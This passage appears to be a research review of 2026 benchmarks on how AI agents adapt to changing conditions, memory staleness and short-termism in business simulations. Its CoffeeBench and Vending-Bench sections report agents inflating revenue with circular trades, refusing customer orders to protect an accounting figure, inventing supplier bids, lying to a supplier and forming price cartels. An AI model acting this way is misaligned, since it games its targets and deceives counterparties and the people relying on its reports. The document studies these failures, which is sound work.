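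Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the highest possible score. The table gives the best score within a series and the average over all its episodes.

| Player | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Three best people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
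| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues compared how much players repeated themselves in the ten games that stay the same from one episode to the next. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of actions, consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for the three best people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and agents did so 52 times out of 238 (22%). They conclude that people try more varied strategies, while agents more often reuse what has worked.

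The comparison favours people in two ways. It compares the three highest-scoring people in each game with all the agents' runs, and players chosen for their high scores will tend to have set more personal bests. The agents were six versions of Claude Opus 5 with different memory methods, and the one that kept nothing between episodes may have repeated itself because it had no record of what it had already tried. Even without these problems, a gap in recovery this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

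Reusing an early plan is sometimes reasonable. The rules of these games never change, so repeating a good plan keeps the average score high. The best agents had higher average scores than the best people. People also stopped exploring. In a game about predicting a machine's output, one of the two top players made 40 test actions in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth.

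Individual runs give better evidence that agents give up on alternatives too soon. In a game about fusing gems, Claude Opus 5 saw one combination fail, concluded that it should never combine gems of that level, and went back to a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. The failure seems to have mattered as much as the plan's earlier success, because it led the agent to rule out combinations it had never tried.

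Ten of the games change their characters, objects or layout between episodes but keep the same rules. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and worked out which tastes mattered. Li and colleagues also measured how fast scores rose over ten episodes with and without these changes. The changes reduced the gain per episode from 4.90 points to 2.23 for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 4.10 to 3.51 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5, the stronger model, seems to have relied less on the details of what had worked before.

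ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark of unfamiliar games, shows how quickly agents have improved. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *Learn2Play Bench* notes that ARC-AGI-3 also depends on visual ability, so better vision may explain some of the rise. Still, it is no longer plausible that the best agents can't explore a new environment.

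In a new game, it is clear to an agent that it has to learn the rules, and it has no earlier strategy to give up. After a regime shift, the agent already has a strategy that has worked well, and must first recognize that it may no longer work. Agents in *AdaExploreBench* learned a good deal about the hidden rules but missed most of the reversed factors. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore suggests that an agent can find a new strategy once it starts looking, but not necessarily that it will start looking after a shift.

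### Ten weeks of architecture research

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about ten weeks of real research. The agent had to improve the design of an image-recognition network by proposing one change at a time, training the network and keeping the change only if accuracy rose.

The first accepted change added 21.4 percentage points, about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. Later gains were much smaller:

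| Experiments | Changes accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

For 29 experiments, the agent kept adjusting nearly the same settings and found little improvement. Then the researchers gave it access to scientific papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the average gain per experiment, including failures, roughly doubled to 0.07 points. The remaining improvements were mostly outside the area the agent had been searching.

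The same thing happened later on a larger dataset. After one modification raised accuracy by 0.26 points, the agent tried five variations of it, and all failed. In its notes from this period, the agent repeatedly called for a fundamentally different kind of design, but its next proposal was usually another variation.

The move to larger datasets was also a regime shift, and it was announced. Three training settings that the agent had tuned on the first dataset had the opposite effect on the second. For example, removing one form of regularisation raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the first dataset but lowered it by 0.60 on the second. The agent carried the old settings over, began to recheck them only after a human prompt, and needed several experiments to correct them.

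This is the most realistic case of an agent staying with what had worked, but it is weak evidence about the agent's own tendencies. The workflow required it to build on the current best design and discard any change that didn't immediately improve it, so even an adventurous agent would have made small changes. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame this rule, although they think the agent also became too cautious after bold failures. They had only one run and no comparison with another workflow, so they can't say how much the rule and the agent's caution each contributed.

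### From two options to a simulated year

Two-option tasks are probably better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. The agent sees its whole record in a short prompt, gets each result immediately, knows the only other option and can switch without penalty. An agent that still sticks with an option after it stops being the better one would probably do the same in a simulated shop, unless it failed only because it had to answer with one letter instead of reasoning in writing first.

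Good results on reversal tasks carry over less easily to long business simulations. A shop agent may have lost its early sales figures and kept only an outdated note. Its results arrive late, a new strategy may cost money, and nobody has listed the alternatives. GPT-4o's quick switching in card sorting doesn't show that it could handle these conditions. None of these studies tested the same models on both a reversal task and a long business simulation, so they don't show directly whether performance on one predicts performance on the other.

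None of them varied early reward alone either. The shop could do this with two versions that differ only in the first 20 days, when policy A would earn 100 a day in one and 65 a day in the other. In both versions, A would earn 65 a day from day 21 to day 60 and lose 20 a day afterwards, while policy B would always earn 60 a day. The harness would keep every agent on A until day 60 so that all had the same amount of experience with it. Agents with the lower early income would start with 700 more in cash, so the balances would be equal by day 21.

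The early difference in reward has to end well before the shift. If A earned 100 right up to day 60 in one version, the fall would be larger and easier to notice in that version, which could hide any effect of the higher early reward.

The outcome to measure is how many days each agent stays with A after day 60. If agents with the higher early reward stayed longer than both the other agents and a statistical learner with the same records, that would be overfitting to early reward. If both groups of agents stayed equally long, the cause would more likely be habit, poor detection or reluctance to try B. If chance alone makes the difference within pairs vary by about 10 days, a little over 30 pairs of runs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five days.

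## Stored experience that has gone out of date

An agent may also stay with policy A because it recommended A in its notes and has not updated them. Besides summaries and notes, agents can use records that the harness retrieves from a store outside the context when they seem relevant. They can also save whole routines for doing a task, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls procedural memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a long context window does not replace these forms of memory if every session starts with an empty context. CEO-Bench, another company simulation, clears the agent's conversation every week, so the agent depends on what it saved.

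### How a true note becomes false

The note from the start of this subject, "weekend sales double, order on Thursdays", was true when the agent wrote it on day 28, because the wholesaler delivered in two days and a Thursday order arrived on Saturday. The agent didn't record the delivery time. It had never varied, so the agent had no reason to think it mattered.

On day 50 the context fills up, and the model condenses its notes. It shortens the entry to "order on Thursdays" and drops the date as well. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of loss in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Repeated summarising removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, and the lesson then misled the agent on a similar task.

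On day 58 the wholesaler starts taking five days to deliver. When the agent searches its notes on day 70 for advice on weekend stock, the harness returns the old entry because it is still the closest match. *PACMI* (2026) makes the general point that a retrieved memory can be out of date and still highly relevant to the question. The agent orders on Thursday, the goods arrive on Tuesday, and the machine is empty all weekend. If the agent then writes "weekend sales are weak", it has added a second false note, much as Claude Opus 4.8 kept confirming its own mistake in MerchantBench.

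Noticing the slower deliveries might not be enough to fix this. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *STALE* that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. Their test covers personal assistants, but a shop agent could make the same error by recording "delivery now takes five days" and leaving "order on Thursdays" in place. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), agents that updated their notes after a change kept much of what was still valid but left some outdated content uncorrected.

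### Notes that decay without a shift

A false note doesn't prove that the agent missed a shift, because rewriting can damage notes even when the rules stay the same. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a stream of abstract puzzles with correct solutions and had it update its memory after each one. They compared several ways of updating:

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
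|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Original records also help an agent facing a regime shift, because the agent can go back to sales figures recorded with their dates and check whether a lesson still holds.

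The evidence is weaker for agents that manage their own memory. Zhang and colleagues report that four models improved at first and then fell to or below their level without memory, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, ended above that level (48% against 40%). GPT-5.5 ended lower (68% against 78%), as did DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM 5.2 finished level. The drops from each model's peak are larger, but a peak is partly luck, so some drop would follow anyway.

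### When an outdated note does harm

An outdated note is harmless if the agent ignores it. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a stored shopping routine that added up the cheapest item in each category. In one task, a bundle discount made a different pair cheaper, at $7 instead of $8. The model found the $7 pair with or without the routine, and none of the expected errors appeared in 32 test runs. However, the prompt contained all the information the model needed. That is rarely true on day 200 of a business simulation, when the agent may have to call several tools to find out what has changed.

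*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) tested agents that had to act to get their information. GPT-4o built up a memory in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Yin and Du then changed the site. With one type of memory, the agent's success rate fell from 85% to 0%. Without memory, it fell from 15% to 5%. Each condition had only 20 rounds, so the difference between 5% and 0% is a single round. The stored experience had stopped helping, but it did not clearly make the agent worse than one with no memory. In another version, where the change was hidden, memory did hurt performance. The agent scored 87.5 without memory and between 75 and 81 with it.

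GLOVE, Yin and Du's system, treats each record as a hypothesis. It compares the result of every action with the stored results for the same action in the same situation. If the new results remain unlikely given the stored ones, it repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new ones. With GLOVE, the agent that had dropped to 0% in WebShop reached 90%.

An agent running a shop can't always repeat an action to check its result, since a second bulk order costs money. GLOVE therefore has a slower mode that hides the contradicted record and waits until a similar situation comes up again. In a test with two changes to the environment, the agent recovered from the first change at episode 32 in this mode, and at episode 26 when it could repeat actions.

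### Bus bunching and the A-B-A test

LongBusBench, which Hu and Wang published in November 2026, tests what happens when the old conditions come back. The task is to prevent bus bunching, which starts when a bus falls slightly behind. It finds more people waiting at the next stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind, while the bus after it finds fewer people and catches up. A controller can even out the gaps between buses by holding a bus at a stop for up to 90 seconds.

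The benchmark includes 95 bus routes from Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu, with real stops and road distances but simulated passengers. The shift test uses 25 routes, each with 2 to 11 buses, according to the morning timetable.

The agent is GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off, and it doesn't set the holding times itself. Every 15 minutes it picks one of seven programs, and software then applies that program to each bus every five minutes. One program never holds a bus. The other six use the rule

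hold = gain × (gap behind − gap ahead)

with different gains and upper limits, and never a negative hold. If a bus is 180 seconds behind the one in front and 300 seconds ahead of the one behind, a gain of 0.5 holds it for 60 seconds.

Each eight-hour run starts in regime A, switches to regime B for four hours, and then returns to A, all without notice. The agent starts out knowing from development runs which program is best in A. In B, this program is at least 10% worse than the best alternative, though still better than no holding.

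### How MEMBus suspends a procedure

Hu and Wang's memory system, MEMBus, keeps a card for each program. The card summarises how that program's past results compared with no holding, and links to the original records, which include the conditions at the time. It also predicts how many passengers will be waiting as the run goes on.

A card starts with the maximum support of 3. At each review, MEMBus compares the actual queue with the prediction. A mismatch of more than four times the expected variation removes one point of support, and supporting evidence restores one. At zero, MEMBus stops recommending the card's program but keeps the card and its records. It then tries up to four other programs for half an hour each, so a full search can take up half of regime B.

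MEMBus keeps checking the queue against the suspended card. If the two match closely at two reviews in a row, it restores the card on probation.

These are fixed rules in the software around the model. The memory layer detects the shift and recommends a program, and the model decides whether to follow the recommendation.

### Results with and without a shift

Hu and Wang first ran eight-hour tests with no shift on eight routes. Passengers waited 425 seconds on average with MEMBus and 1,072 seconds with ReAct, an agent without memory that set a hold for each bus. Much of that difference came from the seven programs MEMBus could choose from, since ReAct's average fell to 676 seconds when it could choose from them too. A classical rule tuned to each route did as well as MEMBus, at 424 seconds. Model predictive control, which plans holds from forecasts of bus arrivals, did 5.6% better.

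The shift test did not include ReAct or model predictive control, so their results under changing conditions are unknown. The next table covers 16 routes, selected by a screening rule, where adapting to the shift could help most. The DiLu-style agent looks up similar past examples, and the ExpeL-style agent uses general lessons drawn from earlier runs.

| Controller | Average wait over eight hours |
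|---|---|
| No holding | 1,022 seconds |
| DiLu-style agent | 701 seconds |
| Stale controller (A's program all day) | 675 seconds |
| ExpeL-style agent | 665 seconds |
| MEMBus | 633 seconds |
| MEMBus's rules without a language model | 611 seconds |
| Oracle (best program for each phase, chosen with hindsight) | 560 seconds |

The stale controller is close to a classical tuned rule, because it applies one well-chosen holding rule throughout. Although outdated, it still cut waiting by a third compared with no holding. MEMBus improved on it by 6%, a little over a third of the oracle's gain.

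The results by phase cover all 25 routes. They show how much longer or shorter passengers waited with MEMBus than with either the ExpeL-style agent or a version of MEMBus whose cards were frozen.

| Phase | Compared with the ExpeL-style agent | Compared with frozen cards |
|---|---|---|
| A, first hour | +0.1% | 0% |
| B, four hours | −2.0% | −3.4% |
| A again, three hours | −5.9% | −6.7% |
| Whole run | −3.0% | −4.1% |

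Most of the benefit came after A returned, and almost all of it came from the 16 screened routes. In the last phase, the advantage over the ExpeL-style agent on the other nine routes was 0.2%.

MEMBus took 2.47 hours on average to leave the old program, well over half of regime B, while the ExpeL-style agent took 3.75 hours. After regime A returned, MEMBus went back to the old program in 98% of the runs where it had left it, compared with 12% for the ExpeL-style agent. These figures exaggerate the practical difference, because the ExpeL-style agent often never left. Over the last phase, MEMBus used the old program in 80% of reviews and the ExpeL-style agent in 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

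### What the language model added

On these 16 routes, the memory rules did better alone (611 seconds) than with GPT-6 Luna making the final choice (633 seconds). Letting the model overrule the recommendation seems to have made the results worse overall.

When Hu and Wang gave the model a stale recommendation and live feedback but no memory layer, passengers waited 22.8% longer than with the learning system, and waits were longer on all 16 routes tested. In a similar test, passengers waited about 23% longer with a controller that kept its stale cards than with the learning system. If the two tests are comparable, live feedback made almost no difference to the model's choices.

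This is good evidence that a model can be given the relevant figures and still follow outdated advice. It is much weaker evidence about the best agents of December 2026, because GPT-6 Luna had to choose without reasoning first. Three other models also did 10% to 13% better with MEMBus than with ExpeL-style memory after A returned, but that result is about the memory system rather than what the models could do alone.

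The model also sometimes failed to follow good recommendations. In a separate test, the passenger load rose gradually over seven days until the best choice was often to stop holding buses. MEMBus recommended this, but the model followed its recommendations less and less often, from 100% of reviews on the first day to 23% on the last. It seems to have relied on the older records, which favoured holding. Passengers waited 13.6% longer than when the memory rules ran without the model. Correcting the memory is therefore not always enough if the agent still has access to the old evidence and gives it more weight.

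### Deleting or suspending a note

When a regime may return, an agent can either delete an outdated note or suspend it. Hu and Wang couldn't compare the two directly because their runs never triggered a deletion, but they did test suspension without reactivation, which affects the agent's choices in much the same way as deletion. This added 126 seconds to the average wait after regime A returned, compared with 461 seconds when no memory rules were active. The best of the 16 combinations of rules they tried without a language model used suspension and reactivation but no other updating. At 564 seconds over the whole run, it almost matched the oracle.

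Replacing an old record with the newest one can also cause problems, because the agent may keep avoiding a move that has become safe again. Yin and Du tested Qwen3-30B on FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must avoid holes in the ice. A first change made it dangerous to move down from a certain position, and a second made the move safe again. An agent that kept only its latest result for each move never tried moving down in 381 actions after the second change, so it never learned that the danger had passed. It won none of its 20 games in that phase. With GLOVE, the agent won 15, because the system rechecks records that appear out of date.

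MEMBus can avoid such tests because the queue shows which regime is in force, whichever program is running. In the shop, an agent using policy B can't see which regime is in force, so it has to keep testing policy A.

Suppose A fails for 40 days and then recovers. Each test during the bad spell costs 80, and each day of delay after the recovery costs 40. If the agent tests A every *T* days, it loses about

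80 · 40/*T* + 40 · *T*/2

Testing about every 13 days gives the smallest loss, about 506. Keeping the note is worthwhile if A then stays profitable for more than about 13 days. An agent that had deleted the note would have no particular reason to run the tests.

Suspension also carries the risk that a bad note will be reactivated. Hu and Wang forged records to make a poor program look better than all the others and gave them to both MEMBus and the ExpeL-style agent. MEMBus suspended the forged card in 43 of 48 runs but later reactivated it in 42, because the queue seemed to match the forged prediction. Passengers waited 3% longer with MEMBus than with the ExpeL-style agent over the first five hours, but 17% less over the last three, because the ExpeL-style agent used the forged program almost continuously.

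## Short-term measures against long-term results

An agent may know that policy A has stopped paying and still keep it, because switching costs money now. The agent running the shop faced this choice in the version where switching to policy B cost 1,000. An agent that switched immediately would be 440 worse off a week after the shift than one that kept policy A, but 2,200 better off by day 100.

### What would count as short-termism

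Short-termism means giving up a larger later return for a smaller, more visible one when the agent could have known the later return was larger. The shop agent is short-termist if it knows what both policies earn, can afford to switch and has time to recover the cost, but stays with A because A makes this week's balance look better.

An agent can also have good reasons to stay. If it wrongly expects A to recover within days, its error is in the forecast, and staying is a sensible response to it. If it has only 1,050 in the bank, paying 1,000 to move would leave it with 50, and one bad week might then end the run. On day 89, only 12 days remain, so moving would gain 960 and cost 1,000.

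Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the agent to predict its final balance under each policy before it chooses. If it predicts that B will leave it richer, has plenty of cash and still picks A, then bad forecasting and fear of bankruptcy probably don't explain the choice.

Researchers could also measure how far ahead the agent looks. A move that costs *c* and gains *g* a day pays for itself after *c*/*g* days. Here *g* is 80, so an agent that accepts a cost of 400 but refuses one of 1,000 is acting as if the run had between 5 and 12.5 days left, although on day 61 it has 40.

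### A software company over 500 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave agents a task in which nearly every good decision costs money before it pays off. The agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it holds at the end, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

The agent acts once a week, with no limit on tool calls. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding development and negotiating with large customers, and it can query a database of 19 tables. The market has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality for every price, and cancels on a billing day if no plan meets that minimum. The agent has to infer all this from subscriptions, cancellations and complaints.

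Money spent on advertising and development leaves the account immediately, while customers pay every 30 days and research projects finish at unpredictable times. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but ended at $12.6 million. An agent that judged this strategy by its bank balance in the first month would have abandoned it.

Conditions also change throughout the run. Customers' tastes drift, at different speeds in different groups. The economy follows a hidden cycle, and the agent sees only averages that arrive late. Rivals launch better products from time to time, which abruptly raises the quality that customers expect:

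rise in expected quality = max(random jump, *u* · *H*)

*H* is the agent's own general product improvement that rivals have not yet matched, and *u* is a random share between 20% and 50%. If *H* is 10 points and *u* is 30%, expectations rise by at least 3 points. Rivals catch up more slowly with improvements aimed at a single customer group, so the advantage from them lasts longer. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into such improvements, Claude Opus 4.8 put 51%, and Grok 4.20 put 11%.

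Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. All 16 are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The table lists ten of the models and a scripted baseline.

| Player | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
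| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | $0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |
| Scripted baseline | – | $15.76 million |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with. The study has no baseline that does nothing, so it isn't clear how many models would have scored better by leaving it in the bank.

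### How far to trust the ranking

A model's best run of three can overstate how well it usually does. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so it averaged $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero, while Fable 5 averaged at least $4.2 million. Kimi K2.6 had no bankruptcies in three runs, but that is compatible with a true bankruptcy rate of up to 71%. Every run used the same random seed, so a different set of rival launches could change the models' ranking.

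The best-run figures have already changed a great deal. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 June, reported $47.1 million for the better of Fable 5's two runs. Chen and colleagues noted on the benchmark's website at the time that some of Fable 5's requests had fallen back to Opus 4.8 after a refusal. In the first version of the abstract, GPT-5.5 was one of only two models to finish above $1 million, but its best run is now $33,000.

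The scripted baseline is a demanding comparison because Chen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions on the same seed they used for the models. It also places its advertising using the simulator's table of which channels work best, and agents can't see that table.

The baseline sets its prices once and serves a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on development for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising, and it stops only if cash falls to $100,000. With no revenue, it would reach that floor in about 130 days, not counting server costs. It adjusts server capacity but otherwise hardly responds to changing conditions. A high score in CEO-Bench may therefore depend more on continuing to invest than on adapting.

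### Three Claude models and their memos

Chen and colleagues compared the memos that three Claude models wrote to themselves during their best CEO-Bench runs. Fable 5 kept trying new ways to run the company and was still adjusting its plan late in the run. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became more passive once it had built up cash. Opus 4.7 narrowed its options much earlier and repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash.

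Opus 4.7 comes closest to short-termism. It tried to protect its cash but lost 93% of it, because a company that stops investing keeps paying its running costs while rivals improve. However, its reasons for cutting investment are unclear from the memos. One of its other runs went bankrupt on day 243, so guarding against bankruptcy was reasonable. If early mistakes had already used up most of the $1 million, cutting costs may have been the best option left.

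The harness may also have contributed. Because it clears the conversation every week, an agent that once wrote "preserve cash" in its memory file would keep reading that advice long after the reason for it had gone.

How much the agents did depended partly on the harness. Fable 5 took fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money in Claude Code than in the researchers' minimal harness, and the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions in Claude Code and Codex, which are designed for programming, discouraged activity. But taking more turns doesn't reliably improve results. In the main test, Fable 5 averaged about 10 turns a week, while GLM 5.1 averaged about 99 and went bankrupt every time.

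### Two successful runs that ended with no customers

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made money in their best runs and then lost every customer, Opus 4.8 around the middle of the run and Sol by day 420. This would be a disaster for a real company, but customers who remain on day 500 add nothing to the CEO-Bench score, so an agent should at some point stop investing in them and collect what they still pay.

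When to stop advertising depends on how long a new customer takes to repay the cost of winning them. If a customer costs $60 to win and pays $25 every 30 days, the third payment recovers the cost 90 days after signup. In a 500-day run, advertising therefore stops being worthwhile after day 410. Existing customers are worth keeping as long as they bring in more than they cost.

By this standard, Sol's decision looks defensible. Fable 5 provides a rough comparison, because it kept its customers to the end. On day 469 it had $12.59 million and about 7,000 customers, who added only about $43,000 in the last month, bringing its final total to $12.63 million. On day 469 it had forecast an average outcome slightly below the cash it already held. If Sol's customers were similar, letting them go early cost it little, though 80 days is much longer than a month and nobody knows what Sol could have earned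 in that time.

The end date doesn't explain Opus 4.8's case well, because about half the run was left. Its records suggest that the customers left before it could decide to harvest them. On day 231, it analysed nearly 16,000 subscriptions that had come up for renewal and found that customers had cancelled 85% of them. All 10,613 of the more recent customers on the cheapest plan had cancelled. Opus 4.8 may have failed to keep up with rivals, or its pricing may have attracted people who were never likely to stay.

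Whether Opus 4.8 was short-sighted depends on what it could still have done. Researchers could copy its run on day 231 and let a script continue from there, spending steadily on one customer group. If the script finished well above $2.4 million, the agent gave up a return within reach. If the script went bankrupt, the agent was right to keep its cash.

### Forecasts, a shorter run and no rivals

Chen and colleagues asked each agent every week to predict its cash four weeks ahead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which all went bankrupt in every run. This points to poor forecasting, rather than a preference for quick returns, as a cause of the bankruptcies.

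However, the comparison uses only forecasts from the first four weeks, so none extends beyond about day 56. Agents also control most of their own spending, and an agent with a simple plan can easily predict its cash. Forecasts from later in the run would be more useful, especially around the time Opus 4.8 became passive.

In a second test, the researchers shortened the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. Every model still finished below its starting cash, and the researchers conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. That may be true, but the losses aren't evidence of short-termism, because a short-sighted agent would have kept its money. In the longer run, Fable 5's cash was well below $1 million on day 30 even though its strategy eventually succeeded, and a 50-day run leaves little time for such spending to pay off. Agents that lost money either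 ran the company badly or invested for returns beyond the 50 days.

In a third test, using only Claude Sonnet 4.6, Chen and colleagues weakened or removed the rivals. The agent did much better with no rivals, and they conclude that change is a crucial part of what makes the task hard. But rivals only ever raise customers' expectations, so removing them makes the market easier as well as more stable. A fairer control would hold expectations at a high level from the start. If Sonnet 4.6 did equally badly in that version, the cause would be the difficulty of the market and not the change.

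### Coffee companies with a revenue target

An agent given a performance target may reach it in ways that do nothing for the business. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated coffee market with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a model. When the agents only had to maximise net income over 90 days, the researchers saw no misconduct.

They then ran 30-day versions in which both roasters had a target higher than any model had reached without one. In one version, a roaster needed $20,000 in revenue or its board would replace it. In another, it needed $8,000 in net income. GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster, and four models took turns running the second. Neither roaster knew about the other's target.

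GPT-6 Astra often proposed or agreed to circular trades, in which the two roasters sell each other goods at inflated prices. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. The trades added $30,000 to each roaster's revenue but left neither better off.

The same trick can inflate profit. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, when it had cost about $7. Each recorded the profit from its sale immediately. The coffee it bought counted as stock worth $12,000 and would become an expense only when the roaster used or sold it.

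The experiments also included a rule that writes overpriced stock down to market value at the end of the run. The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated circular trade.

| Second roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no write-down | Income target, with write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

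Without the write-down, inflated trades took place in 14 of 18 runs with the first three partners and in none of six with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Sonnet 5.5 had the same target as the others but turned the trades down because they had no economic substance.

The $12,000 trade then began to damage the real business. On days 14 and 15, the second roaster refused orders from both retailers, because roasting would have used up the overpriced coffee first and turned its paper profit into a loss. With the write-down in force, two copies of GPT-6 Astra found another method, which was to stop selling specialty coffee to retailers near the end and sell it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

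The experiment is better evidence about what agents will do for a badly chosen measure than about how far ahead they look. The revenue instructions told the agents that nothing else counted and that they could use any method. Agents that turned away paying customers to protect an accounting figure gave up no later reward, because the run ended after 30 days and the company's health wasn't part of the score. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades, and the agents tried legitimate methods such as selling below cost.

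### Deception and price-fixing in Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench, agents have misbehaved without any target or threat. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids during the runs that set a record balance in July. Andon Labs reports that the model also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Vending-Bench Arena games against other agents.

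*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a July game that included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched the lower price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5, but management never intervened.

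Sol's betrayal may have been a good decision by the rules of the game. If the three machines had shared sales equally, each would have earned 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. By undercutting the others, Sol could earn 64 cents a bottle on nearly all sales, almost three times as much in total, until the others responded. If they only matched its price, Sol would lose one cent a bottle from then on, but it risked a longer price war. TechFeed gives the final balances for that round as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

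Other misconduct was more far-sighted. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's prices.

An agent may also use deception to respond to changed conditions. Around day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was looking for a new supplier because its old one had closed. It took the prices it had paid, reduced them by about a fifth, and told the new supplier that these were its old prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, so this was more than a memory error. The lie was a quick and well-aimed response to losing a supplier, so a test that measured only recovery time would give the agent full credit.

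It's hard to say whether dishonesty raises the final balance. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in solo runs and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs, but those runs had no rivals to collude with, so its refusals can't explain the difference.

The simulation also has few of the delayed consequences that dishonesty can have in a real business, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Some agents seem to take possible penalties into account. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 turned down price-fixing as risky and probably against the rules, apparently more to avoid the consequences than on ethical grounds. An agent with that motive might behave worse once it learned that management never acts.

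### A winner that sold nothing

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) tested agents with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the businesses launched on 30 November 2026 and that the ranking used average profit after 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
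|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that had spent nothing would have beaten all three. Fable 5.2 took in $698 and may have had the more promising businesses, but 77 hours is too short for early sales to cover setup costs, and the score did not count customers or experience gained.

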